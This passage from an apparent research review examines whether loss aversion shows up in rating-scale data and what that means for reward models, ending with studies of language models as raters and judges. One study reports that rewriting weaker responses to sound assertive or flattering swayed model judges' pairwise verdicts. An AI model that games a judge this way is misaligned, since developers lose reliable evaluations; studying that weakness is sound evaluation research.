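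Mukherjee and colleagues then tried to remove the asymmetry at 500 rupees. They asked people to imagine buying a product priced at 5,100 rupees and to compare the effect of a price cut with that of an equal rise. For a change of 500 rupees, 56 per cent said the cut would affect them more and 39 per cent said the rise would. With a five-point version of the question, the figures were 44 and 49 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that a large sum in the background makes losses feel smaller. But besides adding the large background sum, they switched from gambles to prices, and people may not think of paying more for something they want as a loss.

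Other evidence makes their explanation more plausible. *Asymmetric Hedonic Contrast* reports eight studies, with 4,999 participants, of how people's feelings about an outcome depend on what they compare it with. Comparisons changed feelings about bad outcomes more than feelings about good ones, because people paid more attention to reference points when judging bad outcomes. A large reference point therefore reduced the pain of losses more than it reduced the pleasure of gains.

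It is therefore risky to apply a coefficient estimated from large sums to small ones. If the asymmetry between losses and gains weakens or reverses when a loss is easy to dismiss, ratings of chatbot replies are unlikely to show a λ of 2.

### Forecasts and experience

The results also depend on whether people predict a feeling or report one. Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues argued in *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* (2006) that people wrongly expect losses to hurt more than gains please.

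In their second study, 51 students received $5 and then faced a coin toss that would win them another $5 or cost them $3. In a pretest, 16 of 21 people had refused this bet. The students predicted how they would feel after each outcome, then rated how they felt immediately after the toss and again ten minutes later. They expected the $3 loss to affect their feelings more than the $5 gain. The winners felt about as happy as they had predicted, but the losers felt better than they had predicted.

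Kermer and colleagues also asked 27 of the students what they expected to be thinking ten minutes after the toss. Of those who lost, about 63 per cent had predicted disappointment, but only 29 per cent reported it. Their most common thought, which 75 per cent reported, was that they were still $2 ahead. The students had not foreseen how readily they would console themselves.

The experimenters created this consolation by giving people $5 at the start. Kermer and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that people who knew about the $5 still failed to foresee how much it would comfort them. A more serious weakness is the size of their first study, in which people ended a card game $4 up or $4 down. Winners were no happier than losers afterwards, but only about 25 people played, split between the two outcomes, which is too few to show that wins and losses feel equally strong.

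A survey of investors found the same pattern with much more at stake. *Financial Loss Aversion Illusion* (Merkle, 2020) used repeated surveys of customers of a large British bank between 2008 and 2010, when markets produced many gains and losses. The investors rated both the returns they expected from their portfolios and the returns they had already had. Merkle then estimated how steeply the ratings changed with returns below and above zero. The loss-aversion coefficient was about 2.2 for expected returns and about 1.2 for past ones. The figure for expected returns is almost exactly Tversky and Kahneman's, even though it comes from ratings. This is the best evidence for the second premise, but it holds only for ratings of the future. An annotator rates a text after reading it, which is closer to rating a past return.

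Some findings still conflict after forecasts are separated from experienced feelings. Charpentier and colleagues' volunteers also overestimated how strongly they would feel, but by the same amount for gains and losses, so their forecasts were as symmetrical as their experienced feelings. *The complaint bias in subjective evaluations of incentives* (Yechiam, Telpaz and Hochman, 2013) found an asymmetry in feelings about experienced outcomes. Its participants made decisions from experience, with equally likely gains and losses, and reported more extreme feelings about losing tokens than about gaining the same number.

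Yechiam and colleagues nevertheless question the usual reading, that losses produce stronger feelings and therefore count for more in decisions. The complaint bias in their title suggests that people may voice displeasure more forcefully than pleasure, in which case ratings can be asymmetrical even when the underlying feelings are not. This reporting bias would call for a different correction in a reward model than a real difference in how much gains and losses matter.

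### When the starting point is not zero

Every comparison of gains with losses needs a starting point, and researchers who use a bipolar scale usually take it to be zero. Mellers, Yin and Berman doubt that people start there. They describe a 2014 experiment in which Berman and Mellers asked 151 people to rate their current feelings from −5 to +5, and then to rate how they would feel about winning or losing $200 on a coin toss. Only 17 per cent placed their current feelings at zero. The average rating was 1.34 for current feelings, 4.26 for winning and −3.54 for losing.

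The same three average ratings show either a mild preference for gains or strong loss aversion, depending on the baseline. When effects are measured from zero, the gain has the larger effect, and the ratio of loss to gain is 0.83. Relative to people's starting ratings, the gain raises feelings by 2.92 points and the loss lowers them by 4.88, so the ratio is 1.67.

Mellers and colleagues then varied the starting point. For example, they asked people to imagine that moving to another city would make their commute 20 minutes longer or shorter. People who imagined starting with a 20-minute commute felt good about it, and the longer commute lowered their ratings by 4.24 points while the shorter one raised them by 2.22. People who imagined starting with a 40-minute commute felt bad about it, and the shorter commute raised their ratings by 3.74 points while the longer one lowered them by 2.02. Salaries,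 winter temperatures and city safety gave the same pattern. Losses had a larger effect than gains when the starting point was pleasant, but a smaller effect when it was unpleasant, which Mellers and colleagues call gain seeking.

When other participants compared the two changes directly, most said the worse change would produce stronger emotions, and this held for every starting point. Of those who imagined the 40-minute commute, 82 per cent said so, although the ratings for that commute indicated stronger emotions for the better change. McGraw and colleagues' common scale and Mellers and colleagues' measured starting point are both meant to reveal the true asymmetry, but here they give opposite directions for it.

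Mellers and colleagues explain the ratings with a version of prospect theory in which the reference point can move to any salient level. A simpler possibility is that the ratings depended on how much room was left on the scale. A person who starts at +1.34 on a scale from −5 to +5 has 3.66 points of room above and 6.34 below. The $200 win used 80 per cent of the room above, and the loss used 77 per cent of the room below. Mellers and colleagues doubt that the limits of the scale produced their results, because few of the average ratings came near the ends. But people may use smaller steps long before they reach the end of a scale.

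Chance errors in rating the starting point may also contribute to the pattern, because that rating is counted twice. If R is the rating of the starting point, and G and L are the ratings of the gain and the loss, the drop minus the rise is (R − L) − (G − R), or 2R − G − L. An R that is too high by chance makes a person look more loss averse, and one that is too low makes them look like a gain seeker. This matters most for Mellers and colleagues' experiments on expected grades, exercise goals and prices, which sorted participants by whether R was positive or negative. In the commuting experiment, the researchers assigned the starting points themselves, so chance errors in R cannot explain the pattern there.

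*Reference-Point Theory* (Mellers and Yin, 2023) extended the idea to choices between a sure thing and a gamble, with the sure thing as the reference point. People who felt good about the sure thing were often loss averse, while those who felt bad about it were often gain seeking. *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (Higgins, Kanze and colleagues, 2018) adds that people may use several reference points at once. If this carries over to annotation, the direction of the asymmetry could depend on whether the rater is used to good or bad responses.

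However, an unmeasured starting point can't explain the symmetry that Charpentier and colleagues found. They measured a baseline, the feeling about the matching zero outcome, and gains and losses still had equal effects when they used it.

The apparent strength of loss aversion in satisfaction ratings can depend on which rating is treated as the zero point. In *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain*, DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues (2022) had 77 students draw cards worth between $1 and $9, after telling them that most people averaged $5. The students rated their satisfaction with each card from 1 to 11, with 6 as the neutral point. Cards below $5 averaged 3.41 points below neutral, and cards above $5 averaged 2.32 points above it, a ratio of 1.47. But the students rated the $5 card at 5.59, slightly below neutral. Measured from that rating, the drop is 3.00 points and the rise is 2.73,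 and the ratio falls to 1.10.

This task resembles annotation more closely than most of the gambles do. A $3 card was a loss only because it fell short of a standard, as a mediocre chatbot answer does, and nobody lost money on it. The students' ratings rose by about the same amount for each dollar above $5, so their ratings of gains showed no sign of the flattening that Charpentier and colleagues found.

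### Larger losses and the range of estimates

Researchers can use well-being surveys to study losses that they could not impose in a laboratory. Boyce, Wood and colleagues (2013) asked whether losing income affects well-being more than gaining the same amount, and De Neve, Ward and colleagues (2015) used international data to argue that people experience economic growth and contraction asymmetrically. Such surveys cover real and lasting changes, but they can't separate the effect of money from the effects of other events. A fall in income often accompanies redundancy, illness or divorce, and a recession frightens people whose pay has not changed. A steeper slope for losses may partly reflect those other troubles.

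The ratings therefore don't support the second premise as it stands. One experiment reproduced the general shape of prospect theory's curve, but with much stronger flattening, and another found no flattening for gains. The asymmetry between gains and losses was even less consistent. A modeller could use these experiments to justify a coefficient of 0.83, 1.2 or 2.2, but would have no reason to expect it to hold for another scale or another kind of outcome. In the table, ratios above 1 mean that losses had the larger effect.

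| Study | Scale | Stakes | Curvature (exponent) | Gain-loss asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charpentier and colleagues | Unhappy to happy; unipolar in one replication | £0.20 to £12, real | 0.51 expected, 0.43 experienced | None |
| McGraw and colleagues | Bipolar | $200, imaginary | – | Almost none |
| McGraw and colleagues | Direct comparison | $200, imaginary | – | Most people find losses stronger |
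| Harinck and colleagues | −100 to +100 | €0.10 to €50 | – | Gains stronger up to €2, losses stronger at €50 |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Five-point unipolar | 5 to 500 rupees, imaginary | – | Gains stronger at 5 rupees, losses stronger at 500 |
| Kermer and colleagues | 21-point, "not at all" to "extremely" | Win $5 or lose $3, real | – | Losses stronger in forecasts only |
| Merkle | Ratings of portfolio returns | Investors' own portfolios | – | 2.2 for expected returns, 1.2 for past returns |
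| Yechiam and colleagues | Ratings of feelings | Tokens | – | Losses stronger |
| Mellers and colleagues | −5 to +5 | $200, imaginary | – | 0.83 from zero, 1.67 from current feelings |
| DeCaro and colleagues | Satisfaction, 1 to 11 | Cards worth $1 to $9 | About straight for gains | 1.47 from the midpoint, 1.10 from the $5 card |

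## What a number on a rating scale can reveal

The gain-loss ratios that researchers calculate from ratings, such as Mellers and colleagues' 0.83 and 1.67, divide one distance on a scale by another. This makes sense only if equal steps on the scale stand for equal steps in feeling. The person who rates an outcome has a feeling about it and then finds a category for that feeling, and the rating reflects both steps:

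rating = g(v(x))

Here v is the value function, which turns the outcome x into a feeling, and g is the response function, which turns the feeling into a category. Economists who study happiness call g the reporting function. If losses get more extreme ratings than gains, the asymmetry may lie in v, in g or in both.

### Thresholds

The usual way to describe g is as a set of thresholds. A scale from −3 to +3 has seven categories, so it has six thresholds, and the rating depends on which two of them the feeling falls between. Because people don't always give the same answer to the same question, statisticians add random noise to the feeling. If F is the cumulative distribution of the noise, and τ_k is the threshold at the top of category k, then:

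P(rating = k) = F(τ_k − v(x)) − F(τ_(k−1) − v(x))

*Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology* (Bürkner and Vuorre, 2019) uses the example of a survey question about whether the government should fund stem-cell research. Suppose the thresholds on either side of "probably not fund" are −1 and 1, and opinions follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About 84 per cent of opinions lie below the upper threshold and 16 per cent below the lower one, so 68 per cent of people choose "probably not fund".

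Applying any increasing function h to both the feelings and the thresholds leaves every rating the same, because each feeling still falls between the same two thresholds. In symbols, g(v(x)) = g(h⁻¹(h(v(x)))), so the value function h(v) with the response function g(h⁻¹) fits the ratings exactly as well as v with g. But if h doubles every negative feeling and leaves positive feelings alone, it changes λ from 1 to 2. Neither more ratings nor a finer scale can distinguish the two value functions.

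Ratings preserve order, so apart from noise, someone who rates one outcome higher than another feels better about it. This is enough to show that losing £10 feels worse than losing £5. But order alone can't show whether the pain of losing £10 is greater than the pleasure of winning £10, because the two feelings lie on opposite sides of zero on a scale from −3 to +3. That requires comparing their distances from zero, which h can change.

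The reference point has the same problem. Suppose an annotator has become used to good responses and marks everything one point lower than before. Her reference point may have risen, so the same response now feels worse, or the response may feel the same and she has become stricter about what deserves a +2. If the value function is a straight line, both explanations predict the same ratings.

### Two raters with misleading scores

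Suppose Carla and Dan each rate how they would feel about winning £10 and about losing £10. They have the same thresholds for positive feelings but different ones for negative feelings.

| Rating | Carla's feeling | Dan's feeling |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | Below −0.9 | Below −3.2 |
| −2 | −0.9 to −0.5 | −3.2 to −1.6 |
| −1 | −0.5 to −0.2 | −1.6 to −0.4 |
| 0 | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.4 to 0.2 |
| +1 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
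| +2 | 0.8 to 1.6 | 0.8 to 1.6 |
| +3 | Above 1.6 | Above 1.6 |

Carla feels the loss and the win equally strongly, at −1 and +1. She rates them −3 and +2, and a researcher who divides the size of the loss rating by the size of the win rating gets a loss-aversion coefficient of 1.5. Dan feels the loss twice as strongly as the win, at −2 and +1. But his negative thresholds are twice as far from zero as his positive ones, so he rates the outcomes −2 and +2, and the researcher finds no loss aversion.

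Dan's answers would be the same if he felt −1 and +1, with his negative thresholds at −0.2, −0.8 and −1.6. This is the doubling function in reverse, and no further ratings from Dan could rule this possibility out.

Real people may resemble either Carla or Dan. Yechiam and colleagues suggested that people have a complaint bias, voicing displeasure more readily than pleasure, which would produce thresholds like Carla's. If people rate losses only against other losses, as McGraw and colleagues argued, their thresholds would look like Dan's. A reluctance to give negative answers, for which there is some evidence, would also produce thresholds like Dan's. *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality* (DeCastellarnau, 2017) cites research in which some respondents avoided the negative side of the scale.

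### Ends, poles and labels

A scale with a top and a bottom can produce curved ratings even when feelings are proportional to money. Suppose the thresholds are evenly spaced, at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±2.5, and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1. A feeling of 2 then gets an average rating of 1.93. A feeling of 4 gets only 2.93, an increase of 52 per cent, because the scale stops at 3. A power function fitted to these two averages would have an exponent of about 0.60, even though the person's value function is a straight line. This may explain part of the strong flattening in Charpentier and colleagues' ratings.

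The ends of the scale also reduce the apparent asymmetry. If a loss feels like −4 and a gain like +2, the average ratings are −2.93 and 1.93, so a true ratio of 2 looks like 1.52.

A unipolar scale, which starts at the absence of a feeling, avoids the zero in the middle of a bipolar scale. DeCastellarnau reports that unipolar scales are somewhat more reliable, meaning they give more consistent answers, but their steps may still be unequal. She classified 83 design choices from the survey literature and judged the evidence on polarity too thin for a conclusion.

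The two kinds of scale seem to measure much the same thing. In *Does it matter how you ask?* (Brielmann and Stolarova, 2015), 242 students rated simple drawings, such as one of a child trying to open a door. Each student used a bipolar scale for half of the drawings and separate unipolar scales of pleasantness and unpleasantness for the other half. The combined unipolar ratings predicted the bipolar ones well. However, this is weak evidence about loss aversion. If feelings are spread evenly between −1 and +1, doubling all the negative ones gives numbers that still have a correlation of 0.99 with the originals.

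A bipolar scale also loses information when an item is good in one way and bad in another. Souders and Yu (2025), in *Beyond the bipolar*, imagine an excellent meal that arrives 45 minutes late. A customer might rate satisfaction with the food at 9 out of 10 and dissatisfaction with the delay at 8 out of 10, but would give a rating near the middle of a single bipolar scale. Similarly, a chatbot's answer can be well written but wrong about one fact. If the rater gives the error extra weight when she combines the two judgments, her overall rating doesn't reveal that asymmetry.

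Labels can also move the apparent reference point. On a scale of "poor", "fair", "good", "very good" and "excellent", the middle category, "good", is praise. A researcher who codes these as 1 to 5 and treats 3 as neutral will count "fair" as a loss, though the rater may have meant it as faint approval. DeCastellarnau found no clear evidence on whether such asymmetric scales give worse data than symmetric ones.

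### Differences between raters

In survey research, a response style is a habit of answering that has little to do with the question. Some people give high ratings to everything, some give low ones, and others favour the extremes or the midpoint. Barrington-Leigh (2024) studied people who use only a few focal values of a scale. He found that this habit was more common at some levels of education than others and had biased estimates of how education and income affect life satisfaction.

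Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measured response styles with calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone, such as how dark a circle is on a scale from 0 to 100. Among 3,358 online workers, people who gave higher numbers on these questions also tended to give higher numbers on questions about their own lives. After allowing for error, Benjamin and colleagues could describe each person's response style with two numbers: a shifter, which moves all their ratings up or down, and a stretcher, which spreads them out or draws them together. When they tested people again, typically seven weeks later, about half of the variation in the shifter and nearly 90 per cent of the variation in the stretcher had persisted.

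Stretching the scale leaves a loss-aversion ratio unchanged, because it multiplies the ratings of gains and losses by the same factor, but shifting the ratings changes it. Suppose an average rater would mark a loss at −1.5 and a gain at +1.5, and another rater with the same feelings marks everything half a point higher. Her ratings are −1 and +2, so the ratio falls from 1 to 0.5. Subtracting her rating of a neutral outcome, +0.5, from both ratings restores the ratio to 1. This is a good reason to measure a baseline, as Charpentier and colleagues did.

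The adjustment only makes raters comparable with one another. If everyone's thresholds were like Dan's, each person's ratings would still be a linear function of everyone else's, and the calibration questions wouldn't reveal the shared distortion. A single correction also isn't right for the whole scale. Demographic groups tended to agree on questions with an average answer near 70, but many of them diverged on questions with an average near 55.

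### Averages of categories

Most researchers treat the categories as ordinary numbers and average them. Statisticians call this metric analysis, as opposed to ordinal analysis, which uses only the order of the categories. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, surveyed three leading psychology journals for articles that mentioned Likert scales. Every article that analysed ordinal data used a metric model. They showed that this practice can produce false effects, miss real ones and even reverse the order of two means.

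A chatbot that people like more on average can still get a lower average rating. Suppose many people rate two chatbots from 1 to 5, with thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Their opinions of chatbot A have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their opinions of chatbot B have a higher mean, 1.2, but a standard deviation of 2. A's average rating is 3.93 and B's is 3.79, so A appears to be better. B has many enthusiastic users, but they can only give it the same 5 as users who are merely very pleased. Averaging several such questions doesn't remove the problem, because each has the same ceiling.

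Liddell and Kruschke recommend the ordered probit, which is the threshold model above with normal noise. Given ratings of both chatbots, and freedom to estimate a different spread for each, it would correctly rank B first. (Using the same idea to train a reward model is a separate matter.)

But the ordered probit gets its distances from the assumption that opinions are normally distributed. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, proved that unless two groups have equal variances, some lognormal transformation of the feelings reverses the order of their means. For the chatbots, replacing each opinion u with −e^(−0.2u) puts A ahead again, at −0.835 against −0.852 for B, and leaves every rating unchanged if the thresholds are transformed too. The transformation makes bad experiences count for more, because the new curve is about 2.2 times as steep two units below zero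 as it is two units above. So whether B is better on average depends on how much more a bad experience counts than a good one, which is what a loss-aversion coefficient should measure.

The order of the two averages can change with the spacing of the scale because B has a larger share of ratings at both extremes. About 44 per cent of B's ratings are 5s, compared with 31 per cent of A's, and 9 per cent are 1s, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of A's. If one chatbot had the larger share of ratings above every threshold, its average would be higher however the points were spaced.

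Bond and Lang applied their argument to nine well-known findings about happiness, including the effects of marriage, disability and national income, and reversed all of them. In their online appendix, they also tested whether different groups use the same thresholds, assuming that happiness is normal or lognormal within each group, and rejected that hypothesis every time. The test needs at least four categories, because with three, greater happiness can't be distinguished from more generous reporting.

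### How unequal the steps are

Such a distortion is possible, but not necessarily likely. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, looked for signs of it in what people did after giving a rating. They used roughly 700,000 observations from tens of thousands of people in Britain, Germany and Australia. The more satisfied people were with a home, a partner or a job, the less likely they were to leave later, and the relationship was close to linear. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single rating predicted later actions better than a whole set of economic and social variables did.

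The ratings clearly contain more than order. But the straight line relates ratings to actions, and doesn't show how either relates to feelings. If people leave a job only when they are very unhappy, but each of the lowest categories covers a narrow range of unhappiness, the two effects could cancel and produce a straight line. Kaiser and Oswald also found a slight curve, with the probability of leaving changing faster at the low end of the scale. This would happen if bad experiences had more influence on action, or if the low categories were wider.

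In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) had 1,127 people in the United States and Britain rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then move sliders to show how far apart they had taken the numbers to be. They scored the answers from 0, for equal steps, to 1, for a scale on which a single step covers the whole range. The average in their preferred analysis was 0.17, and about 36 per cent of people said they had meant the steps to be equal. Other methods, including one that compared people's ratings of how tall they were with their actual height, mostly gave scores between 0.12 and 0.17.

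These scores are low, and Kaiser and Lepinteur conclude that most findings about the direction of an effect are safe. They recalculated more than 28,000 estimates from 73 economics papers on well-being. Some change in spacing could reverse the sign of about 60 per cent of them, but a change as mild as the ones people reported could reverse only about 25 per cent. Almost none of the papers' statistically significant main results could be reversed by such a mild change.

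Ratios of effects were much less stable. For example, the number of pounds that would make up for unemployment varied a good deal with the spacing. A loss-aversion coefficient is also a ratio. On a 0-to-10 scale where 5 is neutral and each step below 5 is 2.25 times as wide as each step above it, someone with a λ of 2.25 and a straight-line value function would appear to have no loss aversion. Yet this scale's score is only 0.13, less than the average that Kaiser and Lepinteur measured.

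This is close to a worst case, because it puts all of the unevenness on one side of neutral. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the unevenness varied from person to person without much pattern, so much of it should cancel in a group average, which makes an average safer than an individual's coefficient. But their results don't rule out a shared difference between the two halves of the scale that is large enough to matter.

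### Information that could separate feeling from response

A researcher who wants v rather than g(v) needs data besides ratings, such as choices by the same people. Suppose someone gives equal weight to both sides of a coin toss and is indifferent about taking a toss to win £20 or lose £10. The win and the loss then matter equally to them, so if they rate the two at +2 and −1, their negative steps are wider than their positive ones. This works only if the value behind a choice is the same as the feeling behind a rating, which is the second premise. A researcher who assumes that premise to correct the ratings can't then use the corrected ratings as evidence for it.

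Rating gains and losses on a common scale of intensity requires assuming less. If a person uses the same thresholds for both, a higher rating for the loss means a stronger feeling, however the thresholds are spaced. The researcher can also look for the gain that gets the same rating as a given loss. As with gambles, calculating λ from that match requires knowing the curvature of the value function, and when people rate text, there is no amount of money to put on the horizontal axis.

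Researchers use anchoring items to correct for differences between raters. Everyone rates these items and should give the same answers, as with Benjamin and colleagues' shaded circles. Some researchers use vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people, but raters may differ in sympathy for the person or fill in missing details differently. Shaded circles avoid that problem. However, to reveal the spacing that all raters share, researchers would also have to know how dark each circle looks to people and whether people use numbers for darkness as they do for pleasure and displeasure.

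The remaining option is to make explicit assumptions about the noise. If someone rates the same outcome +1 on some days and +2 on others, their feeling is probably near the threshold between the two. If the noise is normally distributed with the same standard deviation everywhere on the scale, the frequency of each answer shows how many standard deviations the feeling is from each threshold. Bürkner and Vuorre fix the unit of the underlying scale by setting the standard deviation to 1, and fix its zero by leaving out the intercept. That zero is a convention, so the researcher still needs a neutral outcome from which to measure gains and losses.

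The assumption of equal noise determines the answer. A model with feelings of −2 and +1 and equal noise on both sides of zero predicts the same rating frequencies as one with feelings of −1 and +1, half as much noise on the negative side, and negative thresholds half as far from zero. Assumptions about how feelings are distributed across people can matter just as much. Fabian and colleagues (2024) show that when reported satisfaction follows a normal distribution, assuming that feelings do too, as the ordered probit does, amounts to assuming equal steps between ratings.

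Response times might provide a partial check. Kaiser and Lepinteur describe a proposal by Liu and Netzer, who reason that people answer faster when their feeling is far from a threshold. A quick +3 would then indicate a stronger feeling than a slow +3.

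## Ratings supplied by language models

Developers now collect many of their judgments from language models instead of people. The ratings in UltraFeedback, for example, came from a language model. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes language models as widely used in place of human annotators, in both training and evaluation. Researchers call a language model in this role a judge.

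Language models used as judges are trained on human writing, so their ratings might reproduce the loss aversion that people show in choices, the rough symmetry between gains and losses that people often show in ratings, or neither. Whether or not a judge feels anything, a reward model trained on its ratings will learn whatever pattern they have.

### Wins and losses of money

Marks and Vollberg gave ten language models a version of the task that Charpentier and colleagues had given to people. Nine were post-trained, meaning that their developers had trained them to follow instructions and give answers that people like. The tenth was a base model, trained only to continue text. Each question described a 50 per cent chance of winning or losing a sum between £0.20 and £12, and asked the model to rate how the win or loss would feel, from −50 ("very unhappy") to +50 ("very happy"). The models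 rated 20 wins and 20 losses of matching sizes.

Marks and Vollberg simulated 30 participants for each post-trained model and condition. Each "participant" was a fresh series of calls to the same model, with the questions in a different order. The narrow confidence intervals therefore reflect how consistently one model answers and provide little evidence about models in general.

There were three conditions. In single evaluation, each outcome had its own prompt. In the memory condition, the prompt also contained the model's earlier questions and answers. In joint evaluation, one prompt listed all 40 outcomes, and the model returned a numbered list of ratings. Only GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 completed all three.

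Marks and Vollberg fitted the feeling function that had best described the volunteers' ratings, but gave gains and losses separate exponents and scales. The scale is the size of the rating at £1.

The exponents in single evaluation ran from 0.01 to 0.37, whereas the average for the expected feelings of Charpentier and colleagues' volunteers was 0.51. GPT-4o-mini was the most extreme. Its fitted function gives a win of 20p about 46 of the 50 available points, so a win of £12 can receive at most about 4 points more.

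Eight of the nine post-trained models also had a larger scale for gains than for losses, the opposite of loss aversion. Marks and Vollberg call this "silicon gain amplification". The gap was widest for Gemini 3 Flash, with a scale of 37.7 for gains and 13.4 for losses, so losing £1 moved its rating about a third as far as winning £1 did. The exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which rated losses more strongly than gains for amounts below about £2 and less strongly for larger amounts.

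The limits of the scale may account for some of the curvature, and Marks and Vollberg did not try an unbounded scale. But the limits are a poor explanation for the preference for gains, because they would have made that preference look smaller.

### The effect of comparison

Both the curvature and the asymmetry changed when the models could see other outcomes or their own earlier ratings.

| Model | Condition | Scale for gains | Scale for losses | Exponent for gains | Exponent for losses |
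|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Single | 18.4 | 15.3 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Memory | 11.0 | 12.5 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Joint | 4.6 | 5.9 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5-nano | Single | 26.7 | 23.0 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5-nano | Memory | 20.8 | 16.2 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5-nano | Joint | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In joint evaluation, the ratings were almost proportional to the amount of money. GPT-5-nano's preference for gains disappeared, and Kimi K2.5's reversed. In Kimi K2.5's fitted function, a £1 loss is about 1.28 times as strong as a £1 gain, but the ratio falls to about 1.05 at £10.

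GPT-5-nano's ratings formed a straight line because, in 25 of its 30 runs, the model returned the amounts as ratings, with +12 for winning £12 and −12 for losing £12. Marks and Vollberg count these as legitimate ratings because they are symmetric and linear. But a judge that rates essays has no such number to copy, so its ratings might not straighten in the same way. Joint evaluation also changed the format of the answer, and asking for a list may itself lead a model to spread its ratings out. The memory condition avoids that problem because the model still answers one question at a time. The ratings straightened only partly in that condition, and they varied considerably from run to run.

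The memory condition is also the fairest comparison with people, because Charpentier and colleagues' volunteers rated one outcome after another and could remember their earlier answers. In this condition, Kimi K2.5's ratings look rather like the volunteers'. Its exponents of 0.56 and 0.53 are close to their 0.51, and its scales for gains and losses did not differ significantly. GPT-5-nano's ratings were more curved, and were still stronger for gains than for losses up to about £10. The difference between the volunteers' symmetric ratings and the models' stronger ratings of gains is therefore partly due to the models rating outcomes without access to their earlier answers.

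A second experiment replaced the sums with percentage changes in a share price. In single evaluation, both models again had a larger scale for gains (about 18) than for losses (about 11). The difference was no longer significant in the memory and joint conditions.

### Choices between gambles

The same models also chose between gambles and sure amounts. Estimates of λ for the nine post-trained models ran from 0.88 to 1.59, mostly below the human range. The two extremes, 0.88 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.59 for Llama 4 Maverick, are the least trustworthy estimates. GPT-4o-mini took the gamble 54 per cent of the time even when it was worth less on average than the sure amount, and no version of prospect theory fitted Llama 4 Maverick's choices well. The other seven estimates lay between 1.03 and 1.19. Five of those seven models mostly followed expected value, taking at least 94 per cent of the gambles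 worth more than the sure amount and at most 10 per cent of those worth less.

Other experiments also found no consistent loss aversion in language models. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) reports a λ above 1 for some models and below 1 for others, and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports a λ of about 1 for the reasoning versions of Qwen3.

Charpentier and colleagues could predict people's choices slightly better from their ratings than from the amounts of money. For GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 in single evaluation, however, the fitted feelings predicted choices much worse than the amounts did. Kimi K2.5 in the memory condition seemed to be an exception, but a prospect-theory model fitted separately to each run predicted its choices even better. A developer therefore can't assume that a language model's isolated ratings show what it would choose.

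Marks and Vollberg caution against concluding that the models have one set of values for ratings and another for choices. A choice always involves a comparison, and the preference for gains usually weakened when the models could also compare outcomes while rating them. In McGraw and colleagues' experiments with people, by contrast, loss aversion appeared when participants compared outcomes.

### Where the preference for gains comes from

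Marks and Vollberg consider two causes. The first is post-training, because people tend to prefer agreeable answers and training on their preferences may lead a model to overstate how good a gain would feel. The second is the text that models first learn from. Positive words are more common than negative ones in many languages, even though bad events usually affect people more than good ones, so a model may learn the positive bias of the language instead of how people experience events.

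The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, had no post-training, yet it had a scale of 36.9 for gains and 28.3 for losses. This suggests that post-training is not the whole cause. But the evidence comes from one model, which was given an earlier version of the question that did not state the odds, and only 62 per cent of its 60 runs showed the pattern. The provider has since withdrawn the model, so nobody can repeat the test through the same service.

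A better test would compare one model before and after post-training. The closest comparison in the main experiment is with Llama 3.1 70B, a smaller post-trained model from the same family. It was the only model in that experiment without a clear preference for gains. Post-training might even have weakened the preference in this family, but the differences in size and wording make it impossible to tell.

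Both explanations also leave open whether the asymmetry lies in the value function or the response function, since a model may simply be more likely to produce large positive numbers than large negative ones.

### Judges that rate text

Marks and Vollberg asked models how they felt about money, whereas a model used as a judge rates the quality of a text. Research on judges has mostly compared scoring each response separately with choosing the better of two.

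In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs of responses by scoring each response separately and by comparing the two directly. With separate scores from 0 to 100, 59.8 per cent of the pairs tied, partly because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores. With direct comparisons, 3.9 per cent tied. Picks based on separate scores achieved 21 per cent of the improvement over random picks that perfect picks would bring, compared with 61 per cent for direct comparisons. In pairs where the scores tied but a reference score favoured one response, GPT-5 nearly always named a winner when asked to compare, and it was right 78.5 per cent of the time.

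Landesberg also tried to correct the separate scores of five judges with an increasing curve fitted to the reference scores. The overall correlation with the reference improved, but the judges' picks did not, because such a curve can't break a tie or change the order of two scores. For the same reason, applying a prospect-theory value function to a judge's scores can't recover the lost information.

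Separate scores work better with some judges than with others. On a sample of 500 prompts with four responses each, separate scores from GPT-5.2 achieved 69 per cent of the possible improvement, compared with 19 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. In a stricter test with four responses per prompt, choosing by pairwise comparisons worked worse than choosing by separate scores.

Tripathi and colleagues argue for scoring responses separately rather than comparing them directly. They rewrote a judge's less preferred response to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its content. The judge then switched its preference in about 35 per cent of direct comparisons, but in only 9 per cent of cases when it scored the responses separately. When two responses were of equal quality, four judges gave them the same score 85 to 93 per cent of the time, but declared a tie in only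 2 to 7 per cent of direct comparisons.

Landesberg treats ties as lost information, while Tripathi and colleagues treat them as correct answers. Both can be right because they used different pairs of responses. Comparing two responses makes a judge more sensitive to any difference between them, including differences that shouldn't count. Separate scores may be stable partly because they are coarse, so a small change in style rarely changes them. But coarseness can't be the whole explanation, because when Tripathi and colleagues made worse responses sound assertive, judges scoring responses separately still identified the better one about as often as before, while judges comparing them directly became much less accurate.

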